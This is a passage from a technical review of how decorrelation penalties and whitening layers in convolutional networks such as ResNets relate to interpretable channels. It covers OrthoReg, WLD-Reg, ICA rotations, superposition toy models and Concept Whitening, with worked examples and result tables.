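$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp\left(-\gamma\,\bigl(a_i(n)-a_j(n)\bigr)^2\right)$$

The similarity is 1 if the two channels always have the same value, and it approaches 0 as their values move apart. This creates the opposite loophole, because scaling up the activations lowers the similarity. With γ = 1 and activations of 1 and 2 on a single image, the similarity is e⁻¹, or 0.37. Doubling both activations reduces it to e⁻⁴, or 0.02. To prevent this, Laakom and colleagues add a second penalty on the sum of the squared activations, which increases as the activations grow. The total penalty still depends on the scale of the activations, so the method is not strictly scale-invariant, although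 they describe it that way.

WLD-Reg has three versions, which combine the pairwise similarities differently. The first adds them up. The other two put them in a matrix S and minimise −det(S) and −log det(S) respectively. The determinant depends on all the channels at once and shrinks towards zero as channels become alike. If S held correlations, its determinant would be zero whenever one channel was a linear combination of the others, so it would detect redundancy that pairwise measures miss. The similarities that WLD-Reg uses don't guarantee this.

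A more basic difference between WLD-Reg and decorrelation is that WLD-Reg encourages channels to have different values, and two channels can do that while remaining perfectly predictable from each other. For example, if one channel has values of 1, 2 and 3 on three images and another has 11, 12 and 13, their correlation is 1, but their similarity under WLD-Reg with γ = 1 is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or practically zero.

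A simpler way to close the loophole is to penalise the correlation, which doesn't depend on scale, instead of the covariance.

### Penalising similar kernels

OrthoReg, from Rodríguez, Gonzàlez and colleagues (2016), in *Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations*, acts on the weights and needs no activations. It scales each kernel's weight vector to length one, computes the cosine of the angle between every pair of kernels in the layer, and adds a penalty for each pair. The simplest version penalises the squared cosine, which is lowest when the kernels are perpendicular. Rodríguez and colleagues prefer a second version:

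$$L_{\text{pair}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\kappa(\cos\theta - 1)}\right)$$

With κ = 10, the value they recommend, this penalty almost vanishes once two kernels are perpendicular or point in opposing directions.

| Cosine between the kernels | Squared-cosine penalty | Preferred penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same direction) | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| 0 (perpendicular) | 0 | 0.00005 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | Below 0.000001 |
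| −1 (opposite directions) | 1 | Below 0.000001 |

One reason not to penalize negative correlations is that a kernel and its negative can both be useful. After the ReLU, the edge kernel from the first section and its negative respond to opposite kinds of edge, but their squared cosine is 1, the same as for two identical kernels.

The other reason is that a layer can have more kernels than there are perpendicular directions. Four kernels with two weights each can't all be perpendicular, but they can form two opposite pairs at right angles to each other. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues stored four features in two dimensions this way. The preferred penalty allows this arrangement, whereas the squared cosine penalises each opposite pair as much as a pair of duplicates. Rodríguez and colleagues also cite evidence that negative correlations between neurons in the visual cortex improve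 the signal-to-noise ratio. In their test on handwritten digits, both penalties reduced the error, and the one that ignores negative correlations reduced it more.

By their count, OrthoReg also needs far less computation than DeCov. For a batch of 128 images, a 110-layer ResNet takes 6.5 × 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations. OrthoReg adds 3.4 × 10⁸ operations, or about 0.5%, and the number it adds doesn't grow with batch or image size. DeCov adds 3.4 × 10¹⁴, about 5,000 times as many as the network itself uses.

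That comparison probably overstates the computation needed to decorrelate channels, because it seems to treat every position in every feature map as a separate unit. An early layer of this network has 16 channels of 32 by 32 positions, which makes 16,384 units and 134 million pairs. If positions are treated as samples, as in the earlier definition of covariance, the same layer has only 120 pairs. Computing the covariance matrices for the whole network then takes about 7 × 10⁹ operations, roughly a ninth of the number needed to run it. This is feasible, though still about 20 times as much computation as OrthoReg requires.

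Some layers of a ResNet can't be completely decorrelated, whichever penalty one uses. In the first stage of a ResNet-50, the last convolution in each block has 256 kernels with only 64 weights each, so at most 64 of them can be mutually perpendicular. The same limit applies to the activations before the skip connection is added. The 256 channels are linear combinations of the same 64 inputs, so at most 64 channels that vary can be mutually uncorrelated.

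### Why perpendicular kernels can give similar feature maps

Kernel penalties rest on the assumption that dissimilar kernels produce dissimilar feature maps. Belmekki and colleagues, whose simulations cast doubt on this, also proved why it can fail. For a one-dimensional input X with enough zeros added at both ends, the inner product of two feature maps is

$$\langle F_1,F_2\rangle = \lVert X\rVert^2\,\langle K_1,K_2\rangle + \sum_{s\neq 0} R_X(s)\,R_{K}(s)$$

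$R_X(s)$ is the inner product of the input with a copy of itself shifted by s positions, and $R_K(s)$ is the inner product of one kernel with a shifted copy of the other. Making the kernels perpendicular removes only the first term. The other terms remain when the input resembles shifted copies of itself, as photographs usually do.

The same thing happens in two dimensions. The two perpendicular edge kernels compared earlier gave identical feature maps because one is the other shifted down a row, and the image looks the same after that shift.

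Belmekki and colleagues therefore propose a penalty called Convolutional Similarity, which covers all the shifts:

$$L_{\text{CS}} = \sum_{s} R_K(s)^2$$

If the new penalty is zero, the feature maps have an inner product of zero for every input. In the simulations described earlier, making kernels perpendicular sometimes increased the similarity of the feature maps, but minimising the new penalty reduced it in every run, by more than 99% on average.

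But this penalty has the same loophole as DeCov, because shrinking the kernels lowers it. For kernels of finite length, $R_K(s)$ can be zero at every shift only if one of the kernels is zero. This is because the values of $R_K$ are the coefficients of a product of two polynomials, which is zero only if one of the factors is. Training can therefore drive the penalty to zero only by shrinking a kernel to zero. The simulations measured similarity by the inner product, which also falls when kernels shrink, so a 99% reduction doesn't show that the maps became less alike in shape.

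The penalty can also require a lot of computation, even though the amount doesn't depend on the size of the image. For each pair of kernels, it compares every input slice of one with every input slice of the other. In a layer with 64 input channels and 64 3×3 kernels, the penalty has about 206 million terms, whereas OrthoReg would compute 2,016 cosines.

Belmekki and colleagues used Convolutional Similarity either as a penalty throughout training or to adjust the random starting weights before training. On CIFAR-10, a small network with 64 channels per layer reached 74.7% accuracy without Convolutional Similarity, 77.2% with the penalty and 79.2% with 500 steps of adjustment before training. In a ResNet-18, 200 steps of adjustment improved accuracy by as much as 20 points in one setting, with a learning rate of 0.001. They didn't measure interpretability in any of these networks.

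Shrinking the starting kernels might explain part of these gains. All of the networks use batch normalisation, which cancels the effect of a kernel's size on the output. But a smaller kernel changes direction faster at a given learning rate, so shrinking the starting weights could speed up training by itself. This would fit with the large gain at a low learning rate, and with the researchers' observation that preparation helps less when the learning rate is high. Shrinking the starting kernels by the same amount without changing their directions would test this explanation.

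### Whitening layers

A whitening layer computes uncorrelated channels directly. Lei Huang, Dawei Yang and colleagues introduced the standard version, decorrelated batch normalisation, in 2018. It replaces ordinary batch normalisation with the following steps:

1. Subtract each channel's mean over the batch.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ of the channels, and add a small constant to its diagonal so that it has an inverse.
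3. Multiply the vector of channel values at each position by a whitening matrix W, chosen so that WΣWᵀ is the identity matrix.
4. Scale and shift each channel by its own learned γ and β, as in batch normalisation.

Many matrices W satisfy the condition in step 3, because rotating a set of white channels gives another set of white channels. If Σ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal directions and Λ holds the variances along them, two common choices are

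$$W_{\text{PCA}} = \Lambda^{-1/2}U^{T}, \qquad W_{\text{ZCA}} = U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^{T}$$

In PCA whitening, each output channel corresponds to a principal direction. ZCA (zero-phase component analysis) whitening rotates these outputs back so that each stays as close as possible to the channel it came from.

For two channels with variance 1 and covariance 0.8, PCA whitening gives

$$y_1 = 0.53\,(x_1+x_2), \qquad y_2 = 1.58\,(x_1-x_2)$$

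whereas ZCA whitening gives

$$y_1 = 1.49\,x_1 - 0.75\,x_2, \qquad y_2 = 1.49\,x_2 - 0.75\,x_1$$

PCA and ZCA each produce a pair of uncorrelated outputs. With PCA, the first output has a correlation of 0.95 with each of the original channels, so it no longer corresponds to one in particular. With ZCA, each output has a correlation of 0.89 with its own original channel and 0.45 with the other.

Huang and colleagues found that PCA whitening harms training. The principal directions can change order or sign from one batch to the next, so two of the next layer's inputs can suddenly switch places. They called this stochastic axis swapping. ZCA whitening avoids it because its matrix doesn't depend on the order or sign of the directions. With ZCA, decorrelated batch normalisation improved the accuracy of ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The study aimed to speed up training and improve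 accuracy, and it did not measure interpretability.

Whitening fixes every channel's variance at one, so unlike DeCov, it can't reduce covariance by shrinking activations. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, which deterred Ioffe and Szegedy. The computation needed to find the inverse square root of the covariance matrix grows with the cube of the number of channels. Implementations can reduce it by whitening small groups of channels separately, as SaliencyDecor does with groups of 64. But this doesn't remove correlations between channels in different groups, which make up 88% of all pairs in a layer of 512 channels.

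A ReLU after the whitening layer can also make channels correlated again. An earlier example had two uncorrelated channels, one whose sign depended on an edge's direction and one that measured only the edge's strength. If half of all positions have an edge, and all edges are equally strong, a ReLU raises their correlation to 0.58, even if we standardise the channels first.

Whitening makes channels uncorrelated, but rotating the whitened channels gives other sets that are also uncorrelated. The choice of rotation also matters for interpretation. Concept Whitening chooses a rotation that aligns the channels with concepts people have selected.

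### Accuracy and redundancy in ResNets

The table shows how the penalties affected classification error in ResNets. The WLD-Reg figures cover its three versions.

| Penalty | Network and data | Error without | Error with | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrthoReg | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 6.55% | 6.29% | Rodríguez and colleagues |
| OrthoReg | ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 28.4% | 28.33% | Rodríguez and colleagues |
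| OrthoReg | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.84% | 24.23% | Laakom and colleagues |
| DeCov | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 33.39% | 32.26% | Laakom and colleagues |
| DeCov | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.84% | 23.62% | Laakom and colleagues |
| WLD-Reg | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 33.39% | 31.99% to 32.14% | Laakom and colleagues |
| WLD-Reg | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.84% | 23.24% to 23.34% | Laakom and colleagues |

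Neither study measured interpretability in any of these networks. Most of the accuracy improvements are small, and OrthoReg made the ResNet-50 slightly worse on ImageNet. That may not be a fair test of OrthoReg, since Laakom and colleagues used the same penalty strength for every method in their ImageNet comparison. The comparison also doesn't include a network trained with only WLD-Reg's penalty on large activations, and that penalty could account for some of WLD-Reg's advantage.

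It is also unclear whether these gains came from lower redundancy. Rodríguez and colleagues showed that OrthoReg widens the angles between kernels, including in a ResNet-50, but wider angles don't guarantee that the feature maps are less similar. Laakom and colleagues report accuracy and overfitting but not how correlated the channels were after training.

Safaai and colleagues measured redundancy in a pilot experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They penalized the average shared information between channels, as defined earlier, which doesn't change when the activations are rescaled. To save time, they applied the penalty to at most six convolutional layers, sampled up to 128 channels in each, and computed it only for every second batch.

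| Penalty strength | Average shared information (nats) | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.103 | – | 77.36% |
| 0.01 | 0.051 | −51% | 76.97% |
| 0.1 | 0.034 | −67% | 77.48% |

At the higher penalty strength, shared information fell by two thirds and accuracy rose by 0.12 points, or 12 images in 10,000. Safaai and colleagues trained only one network at each strength, so a gain this small is no reason to think the penalty improved accuracy. But the result suggests that a ResNet-18 can lose much of its pairwise overlap without becoming noticeably less accurate.

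The remaining redundancy is harder to estimate. If every pair of channels had the same correlation, that correlation would fall from 0.43 to 0.26. In a layer of 64 channels, the share of a channel's variance that the other 63 could explain would fall from 42% to 25%, a reduction of about 40% rather than 67%. Safaai and colleagues measured only the six layers they had penalised, so overlap may have persisted or even grown elsewhere. They didn't measure whether the channels became easier to interpret.

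Nanda and colleagues tested whether decorrelation removes a more diffuse kind of redundancy, in which a random fifth of the units in a ResNet-50's second-to-last layer can do nearly as well as the whole layer. They trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet with DeCov and eight with different amounts of dropout, then fitted linear classifiers to random subsets of units on four other image datasets. The penalties made almost no difference, and random subsets still did nearly as well as the full layer in every network.

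DeCov may still have decorrelated the units, since Nanda and colleagues mainly measured how well subsets of units performed, not how correlated the units were. They also tried only one penalty strength. But even successful decorrelation might not have changed the result. Suppose that each of 2,048 units carries a little independent evidence about which of two classes an image belongs to, and that each unit's average value differs between the classes by 0.22 standard deviations. Any two units then have a correlation of only about 0.01, so a penalty on pairwise covariance would have almost nothing to reduce. Yet a random fifth of the units would classify nearly 99% of images correctly, because the evidence from about 410 units adds up.

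Layer width had a much larger effect. Nanda and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-50 and found that this kind of redundancy gradually disappeared as the second-to-last layer got narrower. When that layer had only eight units, a classifier needed more than 90% of them to come close to the full layer's accuracy. These experiments did not measure interpretability either.

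## Why uncorrelated channels need not match human concepts

The methods in the previous section all aim for channels with little or no covariance. Such channels can be impossible to interpret, and channels that match human concepts perfectly can covary strongly. Short calculations show both, though the ReLU complicates the argument.

### Rotating uncorrelated channels

Suppose that two concepts, a and b, such as the stripes and wheels in the first section's example, are uncorrelated across a set of images and have the same variance. A layer could give each concept its own channel, or it could have these two channels:

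$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

Their covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathrm{Var}(a) - \mathrm{Var}(b)\bigr) = 0$$

Channels a and b are uncorrelated, and so are u and v, but u and v each respond to both stripes and wheels. If the variances of a and b differ, u and v are correlated, but dividing a and b by their standard deviations before mixing them makes u and v uncorrelated again.

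Geometrically, u and v lie along the original axes turned by 45 degrees, and any other angle works too. As noted earlier, any number of whitened channels also stay white under rotation. If z holds the channels, I is the identity matrix and R is a rotation matrix, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Rz) = R\,I\,R^{T} = I$$

A layer of 64 channels can be rotated in 2,016 independent ways, one for each pair of channels. If the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a covariance penalty stays at zero under all of these rotations. Penalties on kernels don't distinguish between rotations either, because rotating a set of perpendicular kernels of equal length gives another perpendicular set.

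Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, distinguish rotation from superposition as a cause of polysemantic neurons. Their measure of how much of a dimension a feature has to itself is

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of feature i. A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1, and two features that share a dimension equally have 0.5 each. Rotating all the directions together leaves every product in the formula unchanged. A layer can therefore give each concept a full dimension of its own and still have no channel that a person could label. Unlike Concept Whitening, a covariance penalty gives no reason to prefer one rotation to another.

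### Uncorrelated and independent

Two variables are uncorrelated if no straight-line formula predicts one from the other better than always guessing the average. Independence is a much stronger condition: knowing one variable gives no information about the other. Suppose that a and b each stand for a different concept, with the value 1 when that concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and that all four combinations are equally common.

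| a | b | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The concepts a and b are independent. The mixed channels u and v are uncorrelated but not independent, since on every image exactly one of them is zero. A test for independence can therefore distinguish the readable pair from the mixed pair, even though a test for correlation can't.

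Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) explains that once the data are white, only a rotation is left to find, and ICA picks the one whose outputs look least like a normal distribution. This works because a sum of independent variables tends to look more normal than its parts. One way to measure how far a variable is from normal is kurtosis, its average fourth power after standardizing it to mean zero and variance one. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution. In the example, it is 1 for a and b and 2 for u and v, so choosing the rotation whose outputs have kurtosis furthest from 3 recovers the original concepts.

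In *Independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen (2013) says the method's fundamental difference from classical statistics is its assumption that the components are not normally distributed. If a and b were independent and normal, u and v would be too, and no statistic could show which pair was the original.

The best demonstration that the rotation matters comes from language data. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) compared four whitened versions of a set of word embeddings, which represent each word as 300 numbers. The four versions differ only by a rotation. For each dimension, they picked the five words with the highest values, added an unrelated word, and measured how clearly it stood out. For example, "hamster" is an obvious intruder among "windows", "microsoft", "linux", "unix" and "os".

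| Choice of rotation | Intruder score (higher is clearer) |
|---|---|
| ZCA whitening | 1.04 |
| PCA whitening | 1.13 |
| Varimax, a standard rotation from statistics | 1.26 |
| ICA | 1.57 |

The dimensions are equally uncorrelated in every row, so correlation can't explain the differences in score. ZCA, the form of whitening that works best for training ResNets, had the lowest score. This doesn't establish a ranking for image networks, because ZCA stays close to the original dimensions, and word embeddings have no ReLU that might have made those dimensions meaningful.

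Yamagiwa and colleagues also applied ICA to the second-to-last layers of five image models, including a ResNet-18, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The ICA components corresponded well across models, much better than the PCA components did. This suggests that they reflect something about the images rather than accidents of training. However, the intruder test covered only words, not these image components.

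ICA can't find more components than the layer has dimensions, so it can't fully undo superposition. This limitation may matter most for the concepts that ICA would otherwise find easily. In a toy model that Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly, features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, which is typical of features that are usually absent. Most concepts are absent from most photographs. This rarity gives them the strongly non-normal distributions that ICA requires, but it also makes superposition more likely.

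### Concepts that occur together

The concepts so far were uncorrelated, but many concepts in real photographs are correlated. Suppose "wheel" and "car" have a correlation of 0.6, with the combinations in the table below. As before, 1 means present and −1 means absent.

| What the image shows | Share of images | Wheel | Car | Wheel − 0.6 × car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car and its wheels | 40% | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
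| Wheels without a car | 10% | 1 | −1 | 1.6 |
| A car with its wheels hidden | 10% | −1 | 1 | −1.6 |
| Neither | 40% | −1 | −1 | −0.4 |

Two uncorrelated channels can't equal both concepts, because the concepts have a correlation of 0.6. If one channel stays equal to "car", the other has to lose the part of "wheel" that "car" predicts. The last column shows what remains. That channel is four times as active for wheels without a car as for a car with its wheels showing. Its top images would be bicycles and trolleys, and a person might reasonably label it "bicycle".

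A covariance penalty can be lower for a pair of channels that is harder to interpret. DeCov's penalty is 0.36 for the pair "wheel" and "car", but zero for the pair "wheel plus car" and "wheel minus car", because the two concepts have equal variance. Training on the penalty alone would therefore move the layer away from separate "wheel" and "car" channels.

How much harm this does depends on how the layer removes the correlation. ZCA whitening changes both channels equally, to 1.19 × wheel − 0.40 × car and 1.19 × car − 0.40 × wheel. Each still has a correlation of 0.95 with its own concept, so both would probably keep their labels. But the damage grows with the number of related concepts. With ten concepts whose pairwise correlations are all 0.6, each ZCA channel's correlation with its own concept falls to 0.82. The parts of a dog could easily form such a group. A weak penalty would distort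 the channels less because it wouldn't fully decorrelate them.

ICA doesn't solve this problem, because its components are also uncorrelated. If a person's concepts are correlated, no method that requires zero correlation can return exactly those concepts.

### How toy networks arrange correlated features

Elhage and colleagues tested how a network represents correlated features when it is trained without a penalty on correlation. They used the same kind of toy network as in the pentagon experiment, but with features that were always present or absent together, as fur, ears and eyes might be in photographs of animals.

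- With two such pairs and two dimensions, the network put the members of each pair at right angles to each other.
- With three pairs in two dimensions, there wasn't enough room for this, and the network put the members of each pair side by side.
- As features became active more often, the network merged the members of a pair into one direction, (a + b)/√2, and ignored their difference.

The pairs merged gradually as features became active more often. All three pairs stayed separate when features were active at most 5% of the time, and all three had merged when features were active more than about 25% of the time. Merging removes the redundancy within a pair, but a person reading the merged direction can no longer tell fur from ears.

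Activations can be correlated even when their directions are perpendicular, as they are in the first arrangement. In these data, two features from the same pair have a correlation of about 0.74 when they are active 5% of the time, and two channels that read them perfectly would have the same correlation. A covariance penalty would therefore discourage this arrangement, even though the toy network learns it when it has room and it would be easy to read if the directions lined up with the channels.

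Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used more realistic correlations. Their features were the presence or absence of 10,000 common words in Wikipedia passages, and their network had to compress this list and reconstruct it through a ReLU. When the network could use only 200 dimensions, words with related meanings clustered instead of spreading apart. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back when training included weight decay, a penalty on squared weights.

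Clustering helps because interference between correlated features is often correct. If "December" appears in a passage, "Christmas" is more likely to appear too, so a slightly higher value for "Christmas" improves the reconstruction on average. Clustering also needs smaller weights. Storing d features separately and filtering out the interference takes a total squared weight of about d, whereas the best linear compression into m dimensions needs only m. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the difference is fiftyfold, which explains why weight decay encourages clustering.

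ResNets are usually trained with weight decay, so related visual concepts may overlap in them for the same reason. This is only an analogy, since the experiment used word lists and a network with one hidden layer, but it gives a reason to doubt that overlap between related features is always wasteful.

### Codes without redundancy

Redundancy might also make a network easier to decode. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) treat a layer as a communication channel with limited capacity. They conjecture that a network becomes harder to interpret as its code approaches that capacity, because each neuron helps represent many different things.

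They measure redundancy by how quickly the variance falls from one principal direction of the activations to the next. A steep fall means a few directions dominate and the code is redundant, while equal variances mean it isn't. Whitening makes the variances equal by construction, so it produces the kind of code they expect to be hard to interpret.

Part of the evidence is a reanalysis of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks. If features are absent a fraction S of the time, an optimal code needs roughly 1 − S dimensions per feature, so features absent 90% of the time could fit ten to a dimension. The toy networks came fairly close to this limit through superposition.

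In another constructed case, decoding is practically impossible. A network receives a prime p, a number g and an exponent x, and must output the remainder when $g^x$ is divided by p. An efficient code in the last layer keeps only that remainder. Recovering x from the remainder means solving the discrete logarithm problem, which has no known fast solution and is the basis of some encryption.

This example shows that an efficient code can make the *input* hard to recover. But a researcher could still describe exactly what the layer represents (the remainder), so the conjecture about ordinary networks doesn't follow from the example.

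Marshall and Kirchner also tested dropout, which makes redundancy useful. If ten layers in a row each lose a random 20% of their activations, a code without redundancy keeps about 11% of its information, whereas an error-correcting code could in principle keep 80%. In an autoencoder built on a ResNet-18, more dropout generally led to more redundant codes, and random linear combinations of the activations explained more of the variation in the input.

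That is some evidence that redundancy makes a *layer* easier to decode, but not that it does the same for a single channel. Marshall and Kirchner expect redundancy to spread information across neurons, making monosemantic neurons less likely. Their theory gives no reason to expect readable channels at either extreme of redundancy. The theory also applies to decorrelation only if the penalty changes what the network learns. Whitening a finished layer is an invertible linear step, so it does not change the features in the layer.

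### How the ReLU limits rotation

The argument about rotation applies to linear layers, but most convolutional layers feed into a ReLU. Suppose a layer computes (s + w)/√2 and (s − w)/√2, where s is 1 if an image contains stripes and 0 otherwise, and w is the same for wheels. Stripes alone give 0.71 in both channels. Wheels alone give 0.71 and −0.71, and the ReLU turns the second value into 0. An image with both gives 1.41 and 0, but so would wheels at twice the strength, so the ReLU has removed information that separate channels for s and w would have kept.

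Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that a linear transformation before a ReLU is equivalent to one after it only if it just reorders the channels and multiplies each by a positive number. The next layer can undo these changes exactly, but it can't undo a typical rotation.

They checked this on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They transformed one layer's weights, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy recovered much better after random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

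Non-negativity is sometimes enough to identify the right rotation. *Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks* (2017) reviews a theorem by Plumbley about linearly mixed sources that are independent and non-negative. Whitening the mixture without subtracting its mean, then rotating it so that every output is non-negative, recovers the original sources in some order, provided that each source is "well grounded". *Biologically plausible single-layer networks for nonnegative independent component analysis* (2020) defines this as having some probability of falling below any positive number, however small.

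With two sources, the values fill the corner between the two positive axes, so rotating the data by any small angle makes some values negative. Visual concepts are absent from most images, so they would often meet the theorem's condition about small values, but many aren't independent. Decorrelated batch normalisation also subtracts the mean before it whitens, which removes information the theorem depends on.

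A network can also avoid the problem by adding a constant, called a bias, to a channel. Adding 0.71 to (s − w)/√2 keeps it from going below zero, so the ReLU no longer removes anything and the mixed channels work. But the second channel is now active even when the image has neither stripes nor wheels. Whether training avoids mixed channels may therefore depend on whether it penalizes activity.

### When separate channels use less energy

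Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly when mixing variables increases a layer's "energy" overall. In their model, a layer has to encode a set of variables, which could be concepts such as "wheel" and "car", so that a linear decoder can recover them perfectly. Activations can't be negative, and the layer minimises its energy, which is the average squared activation plus a penalty on squared weights.

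Suppose two uncorrelated variables, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each have mean zero and range from −1 to 1. Encoding them in two separate neurons requires a bias of 1 in each, for a total squared bias of 1² + 1² = 2. If one neuron encodes both as $s_1 + s_2 + b$, the bias $b$ must be large enough to offset the lowest value of the sum.

- If both variables sometimes reach −1 together, the bias must be 2 and the cost is 4, so separate neurons are cheaper.
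- If the sum never falls below −1.2, the bias is only 1.2 and the cost is 1.44, so mixing is cheaper.

The activations' remaining energy is the same either way, but it matters whether the two variables take their extreme values together, even rarely.

The full condition also covers correlated variables. Each neuron in the optimal code depends on only one variable if and only if, for every mixture w of the variables,

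$$\Bigl(\min_i w^{T}\bar s^{[i]}\Bigr)^2 + \sum_{j\neq j'} w_j w_{j'}\,\bigl\langle \bar s_j \bar s_{j'}\bigr\rangle \;>\; \sum_j \Bigl(w_j \min_i \bar s_j^{[i]}\Bigr)^2$$

Here $\bar s^{[i]}$ holds the variables' values on image i after subtracting their means, and angle brackets stand for an average over images. Each variable's sign is chosen so that its lowest value is no further from the mean than its highest. The condition always holds if every pair of variables takes all four combinations of lowest and highest values, so that a plot of one against the other includes all four corners of a rectangle.

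"Wheel" and "car" from the earlier table meet this condition despite their correlation of 0.6, because all four combinations occur. The most efficient code keeps them in separate channels, which also have a correlation of 0.6, so decorrelation would rule this code out. If every car in the data showed its wheels, with wheels in 50% of images and cars in 40%, one corner of the rectangle would be empty. The condition would then fail, and the most efficient code would contain at least one mixed channel.

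An earlier paper, *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), argued that non-negativity and energy efficiency make single neurons selective for single factors, but its result covered only independent variables. Dorrell and colleagues show that independence isn't necessary. In one test, removing a single data point from a corner changed the optimal code from separate to mixed. Across many synthetic datasets, their condition predicted which codes would mix, while a measure of statistical dependence did not.

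The pattern also appeared in nonlinear networks. One network was required to report the location of a single bright pixel, first as one of nine regions and then as one of nine positions within that region. With a ReLU and penalties on activity and weights, each hidden neuron encoded either region or position. Without these constraints, the neurons mixed the two even when region and position were independent. Removing combinations at the corners of the range caused much more mixing than adding correlations that kept those combinations. Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern in an autoencoder trained on rendered images of objects, although they constrained its activations differently.

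The theory gives a good reason to think that readable channels don't have to be uncorrelated, but it doesn't guarantee readable channels in a ResNet. A ResNet has ReLUs and usually weight decay, but standard training doesn't include the penalty on activity that separates the variables in the theory. The theory also assumes more neurons than variables, so it leaves out superposition. Because it requires perfect reconstruction, the code must represent even extremely rare images exactly. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the optimal code ignored the rarest cases.

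Correlated concepts also make channels harder to assess. In another experiment, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded only one object. When the researchers left one object out of their analysis, the neurons that encoded it seemed to respond to both of the others. A channel can likewise look polysemantic because the concept it detects is missing from the list of labels.

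### Rotating the channels of trained networks

Researchers can rotate a layer and score the new channels to test directly whether trained networks favour the channel basis. Bau and colleagues did this to decide between two explanations for readable channels. An earlier study had claimed that most directions in a layer are readable, so individual channels are not special. The other explanation is that training settles on a basis in which concepts line up with channels.

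The test used the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Rotating them caused the 80% drop in unique detectors mentioned earlier, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The result clearly favours the second explanation for this network. However, the layer wasn't white, so the test doesn't show how readable its channels would have been after decorrelation.

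Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test to see whether the ReLU is responsible. They compared three networks trained on ImageNet, rotating the output of residual blocks.

| Network | ReLU after the skip connection's addition? | Readable channels after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Fewer |
| ResNet-50 without that ReLU | No | About as many |
| ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design | No | More |

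In the two networks without the ReLU, the original channels were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of them. We would expect this if the ReLU ties concepts to channels. It also suggests that the architecture determines the basis, which a covariance penalty wouldn't do.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The ordinary ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt came with pretrained weights, while Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified ResNet-50 themselves, so the training recipes may have differed. ConvNeXt also differs from a ResNet in many ways besides the ReLU. And the networks without the ReLU had far fewer channels that matched any concept, regardless of rotation, so rotating them could not reduce that number by as much.

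If removing the ReLU had only rotated the concepts away from the channels, some other basis should have been as readable as the channels of the ordinary ResNet-50, though a random rotation would be very unlikely to produce it.

The position of the ReLU could matter a great deal for decorrelation. In a standard ResNet, a whitening layer usually sits between a convolution and a ReLU, so the ReLU can still favour some rotations over others during training. In a network with no ReLU after the addition, whitening the residual stream would leave the rotation much less constrained.

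## Experiments that test decorrelation for interpretability

Whitening doesn't determine the rotation of the channels, so Concept Whitening uses labelled example images to choose one. SaliencyDecor uses decorrelation to sharpen saliency maps and isn't designed to give channels a meaning. Two experiments on language models are also relevant to whether decorrelation makes features easier to interpret.

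### How Concept Whitening works

A Concept Whitening module replaces one batch normalisation layer in a trained network. The user picks a few concepts, such as "airplane" and "bed", and collects example images of each. Training then alternates between two kinds of step:

1. On ordinary training images, whiten the layer with ZCA, multiply the result by a rotation matrix Q, and update the network's weights to improve classification. Q stays fixed.
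2. After every 20 batches, run the example images through the network and adjust Q so that images of concept j activate channel j more strongly. The other weights stay fixed.

In symbols, the adjustment to Q maximises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \in X_j} q_j^{T}\,\psi(x) \qquad \text{subject to } Q^{T}Q = I$$

where $X_j$ holds the $n_j$ example images of concept j, ψ(x) is the vector of whitened channels for image x, and $q_j$ is column j of Q. The constraint keeps Q a rotation, so the channels stay white.

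In the earlier example, the channels u and v were each an equal mixture of the concepts a and b. Images labelled a activate u and v equally on average, so maximising the sum for a gives the direction (u + v)/√2, which is a with no b mixed in.

Chen and colleagues tested the module on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. For their concepts, they used objects cropped from photographs in MS COCO, which labels 80 kinds of object. After one more pass through the training data, accuracy fell from 54.5% to 53.9% in a ResNet-18 and rose from 54.7% to 54.9% in a ResNet-50. The changes in a VGG-16 and a DenseNet-161 were just as small.

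If layers are counted in the usual way, the ones Concept Whitening replaces in the ResNets all follow the first convolution of a block. It therefore decorrelates channels inside the residual branch, F(x), and the residual stream can stay as correlated as before.

### What the whitening does and what the labels do

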